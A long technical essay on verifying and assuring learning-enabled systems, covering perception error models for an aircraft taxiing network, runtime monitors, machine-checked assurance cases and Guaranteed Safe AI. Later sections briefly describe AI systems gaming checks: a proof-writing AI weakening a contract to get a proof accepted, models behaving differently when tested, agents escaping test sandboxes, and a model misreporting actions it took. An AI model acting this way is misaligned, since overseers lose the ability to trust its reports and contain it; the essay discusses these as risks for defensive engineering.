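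The study replaces the camera and the network with confusion matrices built from 11,108 images. It divides the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the angle into three ranges. The model's size depends on the number of bands and ranges, not on the size of the network.

The study also adds a run-time check. A tool used a separate set of 5,554 images to learn rules that link patterns of activity inside the network to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops trying and could, for instance, hand control to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the check.

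| True state | Images | Correct, all images | Correct, images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Left | 2,693 | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Right | 3,304 | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| Far right | 629 | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| Heading left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Heading straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Heading right | 1,972 | 51.6% | 63.2% |

The check improves accuracy in most states but slightly reduces it when the aircraft is in the right-hand band. To find out whether it makes the aircraft safer, we need the whole model. Starting on the centre-line and heading straight, the published transition probabilities give these results after three moves:

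| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the line | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| More than 35 degrees from the line | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The check therefore cuts both risks by more than half. Without it, perception has an 18% chance of getting every position and heading right over the three moves, yet the aircraft stays within its limits in more than 97% of runs.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison. The model assumes that one wrong turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole band, that errors in position and heading are independent, and that repeated pictures are independent. Under the last assumption, ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the modelled system almost never gives up. But if the network rejects a picture because of glare, it will probably reject the next one too.

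### What perception must satisfy in the worst case

The calculation so far relies on measured error rates. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and worked out which ones would still leave the aircraft safe.

They first confirmed that the controller is safe with perfect perception. They then removed the camera and the network from the model and had a program trace every sequence of estimates that leads to a safety violation. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the perception system that guarantees the aircraft's safety. A perception system that can produce any other sequence can lead to a violation.

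The assumption also yields requirements for single images. In a version with three position bands, if the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The last two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is what the aircraft needs. Like a perception contract, this requirement lets developers test a network without penalising it for harmless errors.

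The program scales well to larger numbers of possible estimates. With 303, it took 82 seconds and produced an assumption with 301 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states.

Nobody can prove that the network satisfies the assumption, so the study uses the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate it. The monitor needs only the estimates. In the model, the starting position is known and every command has a predictable effect, so the monitor can track the aircraft's true position from the commands alone. If a real aircraft skidded on a wet taxiway, the monitor's guarantee would no longer hold.

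The monitor also stops the aircraft too often. With the error rates in the study's published code, the chance of a stop is about 8% after two estimates. The chance approaches 100% on long runs, though more slowly if the network is more accurate.

### Checking the parts separately

Model checkers struggle when a system has many components, because the number of combined states multiplies. Probabilistic assume-guarantee checking avoids building the combined model. Marta Kwiatkowska, one of PRISM's developers, and her colleagues have worked on this approach. Let A be an assumption about perception and R the safety requirement. Engineers check two statements:

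- Perception satisfies A with a probability of at least p, whatever the rest of the system does.
- The rest of the system satisfies R with a probability of at least q, provided that perception satisfies A with a probability of at least p.

If both are true, the whole system satisfies R with probability at least q. Checking the second statement requires the number p but no model of perception.

In the two-position example, the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after two wrong reports in a row. Let A be "no two wrong reports in a row during four steps". If A holds with probability at least p, the aircraft stays on the taxiway with probability at least p, so q equals p. To find p without knowing where the aircraft is, engineers must use the higher error rate of 10% at every step. That gives p = 97.2%, or a 2.8% risk of leaving the taxiway, about twice the 1.45% from the full model.

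This loss of precision occurs because the separate check of perception has to allow for any aircraft position, while the full model includes the fact that the aircraft is usually at the centre, where errors are rarer. Engineers also have to find an assumption that is strong enough to be useful and that perception can satisfy. In their earlier paper on neural networks, Păsăreanu and colleagues described this as typically a difficult manual process, although algorithms can now help. Separate checking also cannot correct a confusion matrix that misrepresents the network's errors.

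### Errors that persist

A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix draws the error at each step without regard to earlier errors, but real errors often have lasting causes, such as darkness or a dirty lens. If a wrong report in the two-position example has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the risk of leaving the taxiway within four steps rises from 1.45% to 7.2%.

The confusion matrix might not reveal the problem. If testers park the aircraft at the edge and take pictures on many days, they may correctly measure an error rate of 10%. But in operation, the aircraft in this example reaches the edge only because perception has just made an error, and the cause of that error may still be present.

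Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how lighting, a lasting condition, affects TaxiNet. They split its images into bright and dark, and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They then built a model for each kind of lighting and calculated the risk of a violation over 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre-line and heading straight, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 10%.

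| Lighting | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright for all 40 steps | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark for all 40 steps | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at random for every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the original method, which pools all the images. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. If half of all trips took place in the dark, the average risk would be about 29%, so pooling can give a reasonable average and still be badly wrong about every trip. An airline that saw only the pooled figure would not know that taxiing manually in the dark could avoid most of the risk.

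Watson and colleagues analyse each 20-step scenario once and then chain the results. This took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet, compared with 482 seconds for PRISM to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly. They also derive a bound for lighting that changes unpredictably between scenarios. Suppose that from every starting distribution in some set, each scenario has a risk of at most ε and leaves an aircraft that is still safe in a distribution from the same set. The risk over k scenarios is then at most

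1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

They proved this for TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 67% after three scenarios. They caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the models are so simple.

Adding the lighting to the state makes the Markov chain realistic again with respect to lighting. Engineers can do the same for any lasting cause of errors they know about and have data on, but a cause nobody has listed will still make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic.

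### Errors that depend on where the controller steers

TaxiNet is most accurate near the centre-line, probably because its training images mostly showed aircraft following the line. Its overall accuracy for position, 62%, therefore depends on how many test images came from each band. In use, its accuracy will be higher than 62% if the controller keeps the aircraft close to the line, and lower if the aircraft often strays from it.

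The Markov chain allows for this because it has a separate error rate for each state and is used to calculate how often the controller visits each one. In a second study, Watson and colleagues modelled a small racing car that steers by laser sensor. Using the same network, the car had a 7% risk of failure on a track of four right turns and a 34% risk on a track of four left turns.

This works only if the states are fine enough. The model treats all positions within a 3.2-metre band alike, although the network may make many more errors at some of them than at others. If a new controller keeps the aircraft close to the boundary between two bands, the old error rates for those bands may no longer apply.

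### Small samples and unrepresentative data

Some cells of a confusion matrix contain very few or no images. TaxiNet never mistook the far left for the right in 398 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the probabilistic model, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its true probability is 0.75%. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 independent images per state, or 4.5 million for all 15 combinations of position and heading.

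Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the aircraft's risk. They left out every error that never occurred in the data, but the calculation was still so slow that they could analyze only a very short run within two hours. When they included these errors in one even smaller case, the interval hardly changed.

Confidence intervals do not help if the images come from the wrong conditions. In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu replies that the system should at least be safe in the average case that the data represent. She also suggests treating the error rates as unknowns and calculating which values would be safe. In the two-position example, if a is the error rate at the centre and b the rate at the edge, the chance of leaving the taxiway within two steps is a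 × b. An engineer who wants this chance to be at most 10⁻⁶ could, without any images, require both rates to be at most 10⁻³. Testing must still establish whether the network meets these limits.

### Allowing for uncertainty and a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds uncertainty about the error rates into the model. It divides the possible states into small tiles and replaces each measured error rate with a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which transitions have ranges of probabilities and some choices are left open, such as where the system is within a tile. A model checker then finds the combination of probabilities and choices that makes success least likely.

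The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level with a minimum probability of success. For example, with 95% confidence in the ranges, a run succeeds with a probability of at least 69%. Higher confidence requires wider ranges, which lower the guaranteed probability.

To check whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect data there. For each tile, they use Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. If a range runs from 2% to 8% and perception is wrong on 30 of 100 new images, this probability is close to zero. They use the median of these probabilities over all tiles as the score for the whole system.

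They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed probability of success was between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting point. In simulations of the original environment, all 1,000 runs in each of four tests succeeded, so the guarantee was cautious. It was also sensitive to tile size. In a separate comparison, halving the tiles' sides raised it from 3.6% to 99.98%, well above the main results for tiles of the same size.

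Peper and colleagues then added a constant error to the estimates. In ten changed environments, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the validity score was zero every time. The validity score was between 65% and 78% in the four tests without a change. They left out smaller changes, for which they could not tell whether the guarantee still held, though engineers would most need the score in those cases.

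A second test used a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and estimates its position from a picture. The method guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two starting points, both on the final slope with the car at or near top speed.

A median validity score of 70% means that at least half of the tiles score 70% or higher. Nearly half could still score zero, so the median is not the probability that the guarantee holds in the new environment. The 95% confidence in the original ranges applies to each tile separately, so about 50 of the hill-climbing car's 1,008 tiles could have ranges that don't contain the true error rates.

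The model also resamples the environment at every step, so lasting darkness would make its results inaccurate, as it does for the pooled TaxiNet model. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their models become large and that measuring each tile separately takes a lot of data.

### When to use this method instead of contracts

A probabilistic model of errors is most useful when perception is often wrong but the system usually recovers. TaxiNet would break almost any contract that required correct estimates, and a union bound over its errors would give no useful information about the aircraft. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts can't quantify a system's safety once perception fails to meet them. A probabilistic model can, provided that a few states and conditions determine the error rates and there is enough data for each.

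Contracts are a better choice when one error is enough to cause harm, because the model then has no recoveries to account for. They also suit a carmaker that buys parts from several suppliers, because a supplier can promise to meet a contract without knowing the rest of the car. The union bound remains valid no matter how the failures depend on each other, whereas the Markov chain can be wrong by a large factor if errors persist.

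Engineers can also use the worst-case analysis and the probabilistic model together. For an aircraft like the one in the TaxiNet studies, they could derive the contract for perception from the worst-case analysis and enforce it with a monitor. They could then use the probabilistic model to work out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, and whether a more accurate network would make the stops rare enough for an airline to accept.

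## Using software to build and check the assurance case

An assurance case for even a simple brake contains contracts, proofs, test records and assumptions that depend on one another, and a change to one can invalidate many others. Software can track these dependencies, check the proofs and look for gaps if engineers write the specifications in a form it can process.

### From a contract to an assurance case

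ScenicProver, built by Vin and colleagues, covers every step from contract to assurance case. In their braking study, the top-level claim is that the gap to the car ahead always stays above 5 metres.

The engineer first describes each component's interface, with a type for every input and output, and writes its contract in temporal logic. For example, the control system contains a safety filter that can override the ordinary throttle controller, and the filter's contract guarantees full braking whenever the measured distance falls to a danger threshold.

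ScenicProver turns this contract into a proof obligation, an exact statement that someone has to prove. It translates the filter's code and contract into the language of Lean 4, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. The engineer supplies the proof, written by a person or another program, and Lean accepts or rejects it.

Nobody can prove that perception is accurate in every situation, so ScenicProver tests it in simulation. It records the scenario file, the computing time, and how many runs passed, failed or were discarded, and attaches this record to the claim.

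A program called Pacti then combines the contracts. It derives a contract for the whole control system from the filter's alone, because the filter can override the throttle controller. Pacti also composes the contracts for perception, control and the actuator, while ScenicProver adds up their failure probabilities. The last step is to prove that the composed contract refines the claim about the 5-metre gap.

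ScenicProver prints the result as an indented text, with each claim followed by its assumptions, bound and evidence. A regulator can trace the 94.59% at the top back to the test runs and the assumption about the brakes.

The specification has to supply something at each step.

| Step | What the specification must supply | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contract | Machine-readable types for all inputs and outputs | Software cannot detect components that do not fit together |
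| Generate the proof obligation | A logic with a defined meaning | Two people can prove different things from the same sentence |
| Attach a proof or test result | Identifiers for the exact component, scenario and proof | Tests of an old version support a claim about a new one |
| Combine the bounds | Stated assumptions and a shared operational profile | The sum mixes failure rates from different conditions |
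| Produce the case | A source for every assumption | Readers cannot tell a measurement from a guess |

The printed cases only partly meet the need for identifiers. They identify each scenario file by a hash, a number computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone edits them. Both braking analyses show the same hash, so a reader can confirm that they used the same file. But the cases identify components only by name and settings, so test results from before a component was retrained would still look current.

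### What Pacti and Lean can decide

Pacti can compose or merge two contracts and can sometimes determine whether one refines another, but it does not examine the components themselves. If an engineer enters a false contract for the radar, Pacti will still combine it with the others.

Refinement can also be undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. The proof about the 5-metre gap involves nonlinear arithmetic and rounding to whole numbers. Rounding arises when simulated time moves in steps. For example, a car that loses 0.9 metres per second at each step would need 5.6 steps to stop from 5 metres per second, so it takes 6.

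When Pacti cannot prove a refinement, the engineer can write a proof in Lean. Lean can handle undecidable problems because it only checks the steps of a proof that the engineer has to find. If Lean rejects the proof, the refinement may still hold.

ScenicProver can translate a component into Lean only if its code has no loops and consists of arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum, maximum and rounding. This covers the safety filter but not a neural network. The proofs also use exact real numbers, whereas the components' Python code rounds them, so a distance exactly at the danger threshold in the proof could be just above it in the car.

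### Proofs written by AI

Vin and colleagues wrote all the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took "significant time". For the drone study they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote the proofs in a few minutes. They consider the two studies similarly complex.

This was not a controlled comparison. Vin and colleagues do not say how many hours the manual proofs took, and nobody proved the same statements both ways. Even so, the labour required is one of the main reasons engineers rarely use formal verification, and a reduction to minutes would remove that obstacle.

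The engineers do not have to trust the AI that writes the proofs. ScenicProver generates each statement to be proved from the contract, so the AI cannot substitute an easier one, and Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. Even if 99 out of 100 attempts are wrong, they only waste computing time. The engineers would have to place much more trust in an AI that judges whether a test run was safe, because no program can check its judgement in the same way.

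This protection disappears if the AI can also edit the contract. An AI instructed to get a proof accepted might add the assumption that the car ahead is always at least 50 metres away. Lean would accept the proof, but the contract would be useless. Engineers should settle the contract before the AI starts work and review any change it proposes.

### Errors that proof checking leaves behind

When software checks all the reasoning, most of the remaining errors are in the specifications and assumptions. By Rushby's rough estimates for a verified guard, described earlier, perfect proving software would remove only about a twentieth of the chance of a flaw. If AI makes proofs easier to produce, engineers will prove more statements and have more specifications to review.

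The braking case printed by Vin and colleagues contains what looks like such an error. The median of three readings a, b and c is

min(max(a, b), max(a, c), max(b, c))

The printed contract for the median filter has max(a, b) twice and leaves out max(a, c). As printed, the formula gives the median unless b is the highest reading, in which case it gives b. For readings of 10, 30 and 12 metres, it gives 30 instead of 12.

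This may be only a printing mistake. But if Lean checked the contract as printed, the filter's code must contain the same mistake, since no valid proof could show that a true median always equals this formula. The proof about perception would still be valid as long as b comes from the radar or the laser. When both sensors are accurate, the formula gives an accurate distance whatever the camera reports.

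Simulation might not reveal the mistake either. The simulated laser only ever reads too low, so if b is the laser reading, the filter would behave much like a true median. A real laser that sometimes read too high would delay braking, because the filter would pass its reading straight to the controller. Following Rushby's advice to try proving statements that should follow from a specification would expose the mistake. For instance, swapping two sensors' readings should never change their median, but swapping the first two readings in the example changes the output from 30 to 12.

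The assumptions need the same scrutiny. The claim about the 5-metre gap rests on seven assumptions, including that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second and that the braking car starts at rest with a sufficient gap. A car that entered the scene at 20 metres per second would break the speed assumption, so it would satisfy the contract even if it crashed. The printed case does not give the probability that the seven assumptions hold, so a regulator cannot convert the 94.59% into a crash rate.

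### Searching a case for gaps and contradictions

Much of an assurance case consists of ordinary sentences that Lean cannot check. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way to write such cases, using claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Side claims explain why an argument works, and "defeaters" record doubts that someone has to resolve. For the brake, a claim might be that perception stays within its budget, and the evidence might be a set of 300,000 tests. A side claim would be that the tests match German roads, and a defeater might be that none of them took place in snow at night.

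*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that searches assurance cases for flaws. In its example, a father has to decide whether a student, Tim, is safe to drive his son to a football game. The case for Tim claims that he has had no accidents, but one testimonial mentions a minor one, and the case omits the condition of his car. People can notice such flaws in a short case but may miss them in a long one.

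An author first breaks each claim down into an object, a property and an environment. For example, a claim about ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones, is "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment". The object is "ArduCopter software", the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is "intended environment". Language models can suggest the breakdown, although Murugesan and colleagues call this support limited.

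The software then translates the case into a logic program, in which evidence becomes facts and arguments become rules. A reasoning program called s(CASP) tries to derive the top-level claim from them. If it fails, the user can query the opposite claim and get an explanation, such as an unresolved defeater.

Authors can add rules of their own:

- A consistency rule lists properties that cannot both be true, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks".
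- An adequacy rule lists what a claim needs. In the ArduCopter case, a claim that the software conforms to its aviation test requirements needs evidence that the tests cover all the requirements, that they pass, and that they exercise the structure of the code.
- A completeness rule requires the same property of every object of one type. A rule that every assessment must be finished revealed that the ArduCopter case did not record this for the security assessment.

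For the brake, a useful rule would require every test result to be for the version of the perception system now in the car. This would catch outdated evidence that could go unnoticed in the printed ScenicProver cases.

The analysis depends on what people have written down, so s(CASP) will not report a conflict between two properties unless someone has declared them incompatible. It also treats evidence as fact. A record that all tests passed supports the claim even if the tests were badly designed. It does not calculate failure probabilities, so a case could pass every rule while the brake exceeded its harm budget.

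Murugesan and colleagues tried the approach on industrial assurance cases from aviation and nuclear power. They report positive feedback from the people who write and evaluate such cases, but they don't report what proportion of known flaws the software finds. Without the software, evaluators have to look for flaws by reading, which Murugesan and colleagues describe as labour-intensive and prone to error.

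### Updating the case with each new version

An assurance case can go out of date within days if developers release new versions every week. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Xiaofei Zhao proposes that the software pipeline that builds and releases an AI system should also maintain the system's assurance case.

The basic unit is a machine-readable safety assertion that contains the property's identifier, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a hash of the exact model or dataset, so an old result cannot be applied to a new file unnoticed. When a file changes, the pipeline rechecks only the assertions that depend on it.

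Rules calculate new assertions from old ones. In Zhao's example, a chatbot looks up its answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%. Developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and the pipeline calculates a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is right for a document picked at random, but users ask about some documents more than others. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, the accuracy would be 87.5%. Accuracy, like failure probability, therefore depends on the operational profile.

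Another of Zhao's rules is unsafe. It covers two models that vote on an answer, one correct on 80% of inputs under attack and the other on 60%. The rule gives the pair the lower figure, 60%, which Zhao calls conservative. But the two models may both be correct on the same input only 40% of the time, and the pair would do no better than that if the tie-break chose the wrong answer whenever they disagreed. A pipeline that applied this rule automatically could attach a false bound to any such pair.

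Zhao claims in the abstract that a prototype and the chatbot study demonstrate the automatic blocking of releases that break a safety policy, but the study describes no blocked release. In its final stage, the chatbot is already in use when its rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. Exceeding the policy's 3% limit triggers an alert, and exceeding a 4% threshold makes the pipeline restore the previous version. Zhao presents the study as an illustration. It shows how such a pipeline could work, but the paper gives no evidence of how well one works. Zhao estimates that a full check would take seconds, but reports no measured running times and no count of unsafe releases caught or missed.

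### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is trying to make AI-assisted verification work on a much larger scale. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

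Nora Ammann, the programme's director, restated its aims in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools that let many AI agents produce formally verified work. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport.

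**Specifications.** The programme wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. One kind of specification it should be able to express is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm with the system) − P(harm if the system does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is the harm that the system may add. This works well for unnecessary braking, since a brake that does nothing never stops the car without cause. It works badly for missed demands. A brake that missed every demand would cause no more harm than one that did nothing, so it would pass even with ε = 0. A carmaker would still need an absolute limit on missed demands, such as the illustrative 2 × 10⁻⁵. The comparison also requires an estimate of how much harm would occur without the system, which is another assumption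 for someone to check.

A **certificate** is a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann's standard example is a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down. Suppose a steering system halves the car's distance x from the lane centre at every step. The function V = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the car approaches the centre from any starting point. A checker only has to confirm that V falls over a single step, rather than simulate every journey. For complicated systems, AI could train a neural network to serve as V, and a small trusted program would check it.

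A regulator or customer who receives a proof from someone else needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they were given. Sometimes the producer also wants to keep the design secret. Ammann points to existing work on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A laser manufacturer might use one to prove to a carmaker that the laser's software meets the contract without handing over the code. Adapting this work to large verified systems is still a research problem.

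Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. Its questions include who should decide what level of risk a specification permits, and how to include the people affected.

The May document presents these as aims. Its main evidence that verification can protect a real system comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Ammann acknowledges that writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, and that how much AI can help depends partly on how reliable and aligned it is.

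### The dispute over numerical confidence

ScenicProver reports 99.8% confidence in its result for the car, but this figure accounts only for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the confidence the engineer entered for the brakes, whose behavior is assumed. It excludes doubts about the simulator, the contracts and the argument itself, which some researchers also want to quantify.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* first requires people to judge whether the argument is logically sound. If it is, the top-level claim must be true whenever all the claims that rest directly on evidence are true. The confidence in the top-level claim is then the product of the confidences in those claims.

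The product of the confidences in individual claims falls quickly as a case grows. With 20 claims and 95% confidence in each, it is 36%. Raising every claim to 99% gives 82%. *Assurance 2.0* describes confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon, so it is best to have about the same high confidence in every claim. If 19 claims are at 99% and one is at 50%, the product is 41%, and raising the weak claim to 99% brings it to 82%.

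*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway of NASA (2016), examined 12 such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar methods, which represent ignorance separately from disbelief, and two used other approaches. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, without a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

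Bloomfield and Rushby expect that this criticism does not apply to their own method, because they calculate confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound and because their calculations are conservative. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, reports these reasons.

The first reason is partly convincing. A method that scores unsound arguments can give a high score to a case with a missing step, and a separate check for soundness should prevent this. But neither reason provides the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. That evidence would be something like a record of past cases showing that systems with higher calculated confidence later had fewer failures.

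The relationship between the doubts also affects whether the product is conservative. If we know nothing about that relationship, 20 claims at 95% confidence could give a top-level confidence anywhere from 0 to 95%. The product, 36%, is correct if the doubts are independent. It is too low if most of the doubts come from one worry, such as an unrealistic simulator, and too high if the claims tend to be false in different circumstances.

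Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them only for comparison. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that it is difficult to get robust figures for the individual claims. A team can still use the numbers to decide which claim needs more work, because that choice often stays the same even if all the figures are somewhat wrong. A manufacturer that entered 36% or 82% into a harm budget would be relying on precision that the method does not provide.

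## Applying component specifications to general-purpose AI

An emergency brake has one job, and its designers know roughly what situations it will encounter on the road. An AI agent built on a general-purpose language model may do tasks as different as paying bills and writing software. Engineers can still divide the agent into parts and write a specification for each, but they know least about how to specify the language model, which performs most of the agent's functions.

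### Parts with an ordinary specification

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle invoices. A language model reads each incoming email and proposes actions, such as running a short program to check the arithmetic, paying the supplier or writing a reply. A format checker confirms that the company's software can process each proposed action, and a permission checker decides whether the agent may take it. Any program the model writes runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from the company's other computers.

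| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Format checker | None | Every payment request it passes on names one payee and an amount in pounds greater than zero |
| Permission checker | Every payment request goes through it, and the list of suppliers is correct | Every payment goes to a listed supplier, and the payments in one day total at most £2,000 |
| Isolated execution environment | The hardware and operating system work as specified, and nobody has changed the settings | A program can read only the files supplied to it, write only to one folder, and open no network connection |

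None of these contracts assumes anything about what the model writes. A proof that the permission checker satisfies its contract therefore covers every possible request, including any the model makes because of a fraudulent email.

If the permission checker limited each payment to £500 but set no daily limit, the agent could pay a false bill of £5,000 in ten parts. A daily limit can also fail if the checker handles two requests at once. With £1,500 already spent, two requests for £500 would each appear to fit, and the company would pay both, bringing the day's total to £2,500. The specification must therefore require the checker to finish recording one payment before it considers the next.

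The isolated environment has the most demanding assumptions. AI agents left their test environments more than once in 2026, so engineers have to verify the assumption of isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) advises against relying on isolation alone.

Together the three contracts limit the agent's losses to £2,000 a day, but they don't ensure that its decisions are correct. The agent could satisfy all three and still pay a listed supplier £400 for goods that never arrived.

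### Parts that resist specification

The company wants the agent to approve an invoice only if a competent accountant would. This requirement depends on judgement, and nobody can write it as a formula, but testers can ask accountants to judge a sample. If the agent wrongly approves none of 3,000 randomly chosen invoices, its rate of wrongful approval is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, for that mix of invoices. This estimate doesn't apply to other tasks, such as the same model judging an employment contract. It also doesn't hold against fraudsters, who choose their invoices to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

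Language models add a difficulty that cameras don't have. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that an AI system might detect features that occur only in tests and behave differently in response. Testers could then measure the wrong failure rate even with a perfectly representative sample of invoices.

A natural specification for honesty is that the agent never tells anyone something it believes to be false. To check this, engineers would need a reliable way to find out what the agent believes, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider that difficult for models whose inner workings people cannot read.

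Part of honesty is easier to specify. The company could require the agent's daily report to list every payment in the bank's records and no others, which ordinary software can check. Even this requirement would be useful. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release, was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But the agent's report can list every payment correctly and still mislead, for example by leaving out that a supplier's bank details changed the day before.

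The company also wants none of the agent's emails to lead anyone to do something harmful. In Jackson's terms this is a requirement, not a specification, because the agent controls only the words and the harm depends on what readers do with them. The company could restrict the agent to templates with blanks for a date and an amount, and have someone review every template. But the agent then couldn't answer unusual questions, and the company probably wanted a language model so that it could.

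### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is an attempt to extend proofs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name for a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI system meets the safety specification according to the world model, and produces a guarantee that others can audit.

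The AI system acts only if the verifier approves its output. In Jackson's terms, the world model corresponds to the environmental assumptions, and the safety specification corresponds to the requirement because it concerns outcomes in the world. The safety specification should ideally encode a level of risk that society has chosen, so it also serves as a harm budget.

One of the paper's examples is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. The safety specification requires the Rust program to behave like the C program and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. For an agent that sends emails, a world model would also have to describe how people respond to its emails.

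Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee to a proof that people can read.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which may be improvised, standardised or generated at random from a template |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 with access to the system's internal states |
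| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Establishes an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. A Clopper-Pearson bound from random tests is hard to place on this scale because it gives a number, unlike most tests, but can be wrong if the sample is unlucky. A level 9 bound is always correct according to the world model.

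The levels of world model range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have audited, to models verified against the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model because the guarantee holds in every possible world. The format checker's guarantee comes close to this. Safety specifications range from the verdicts of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

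A world model can be wrong, and the paper shows how to allow for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. This is the familiar pattern of proving a guarantee and then estimating how often its assumptions fail. Someone has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, because the verifier works only within the model.

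### Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI

Many critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, though not on behalf of all the original authors. It quotes an essay by Andrew Dickson, who objects that any proof would concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

The post replies that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct for a machine that runs at 20 degrees and for one that runs at 45. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people similarly, with a set of possible behaviours that the verifier must check in full.

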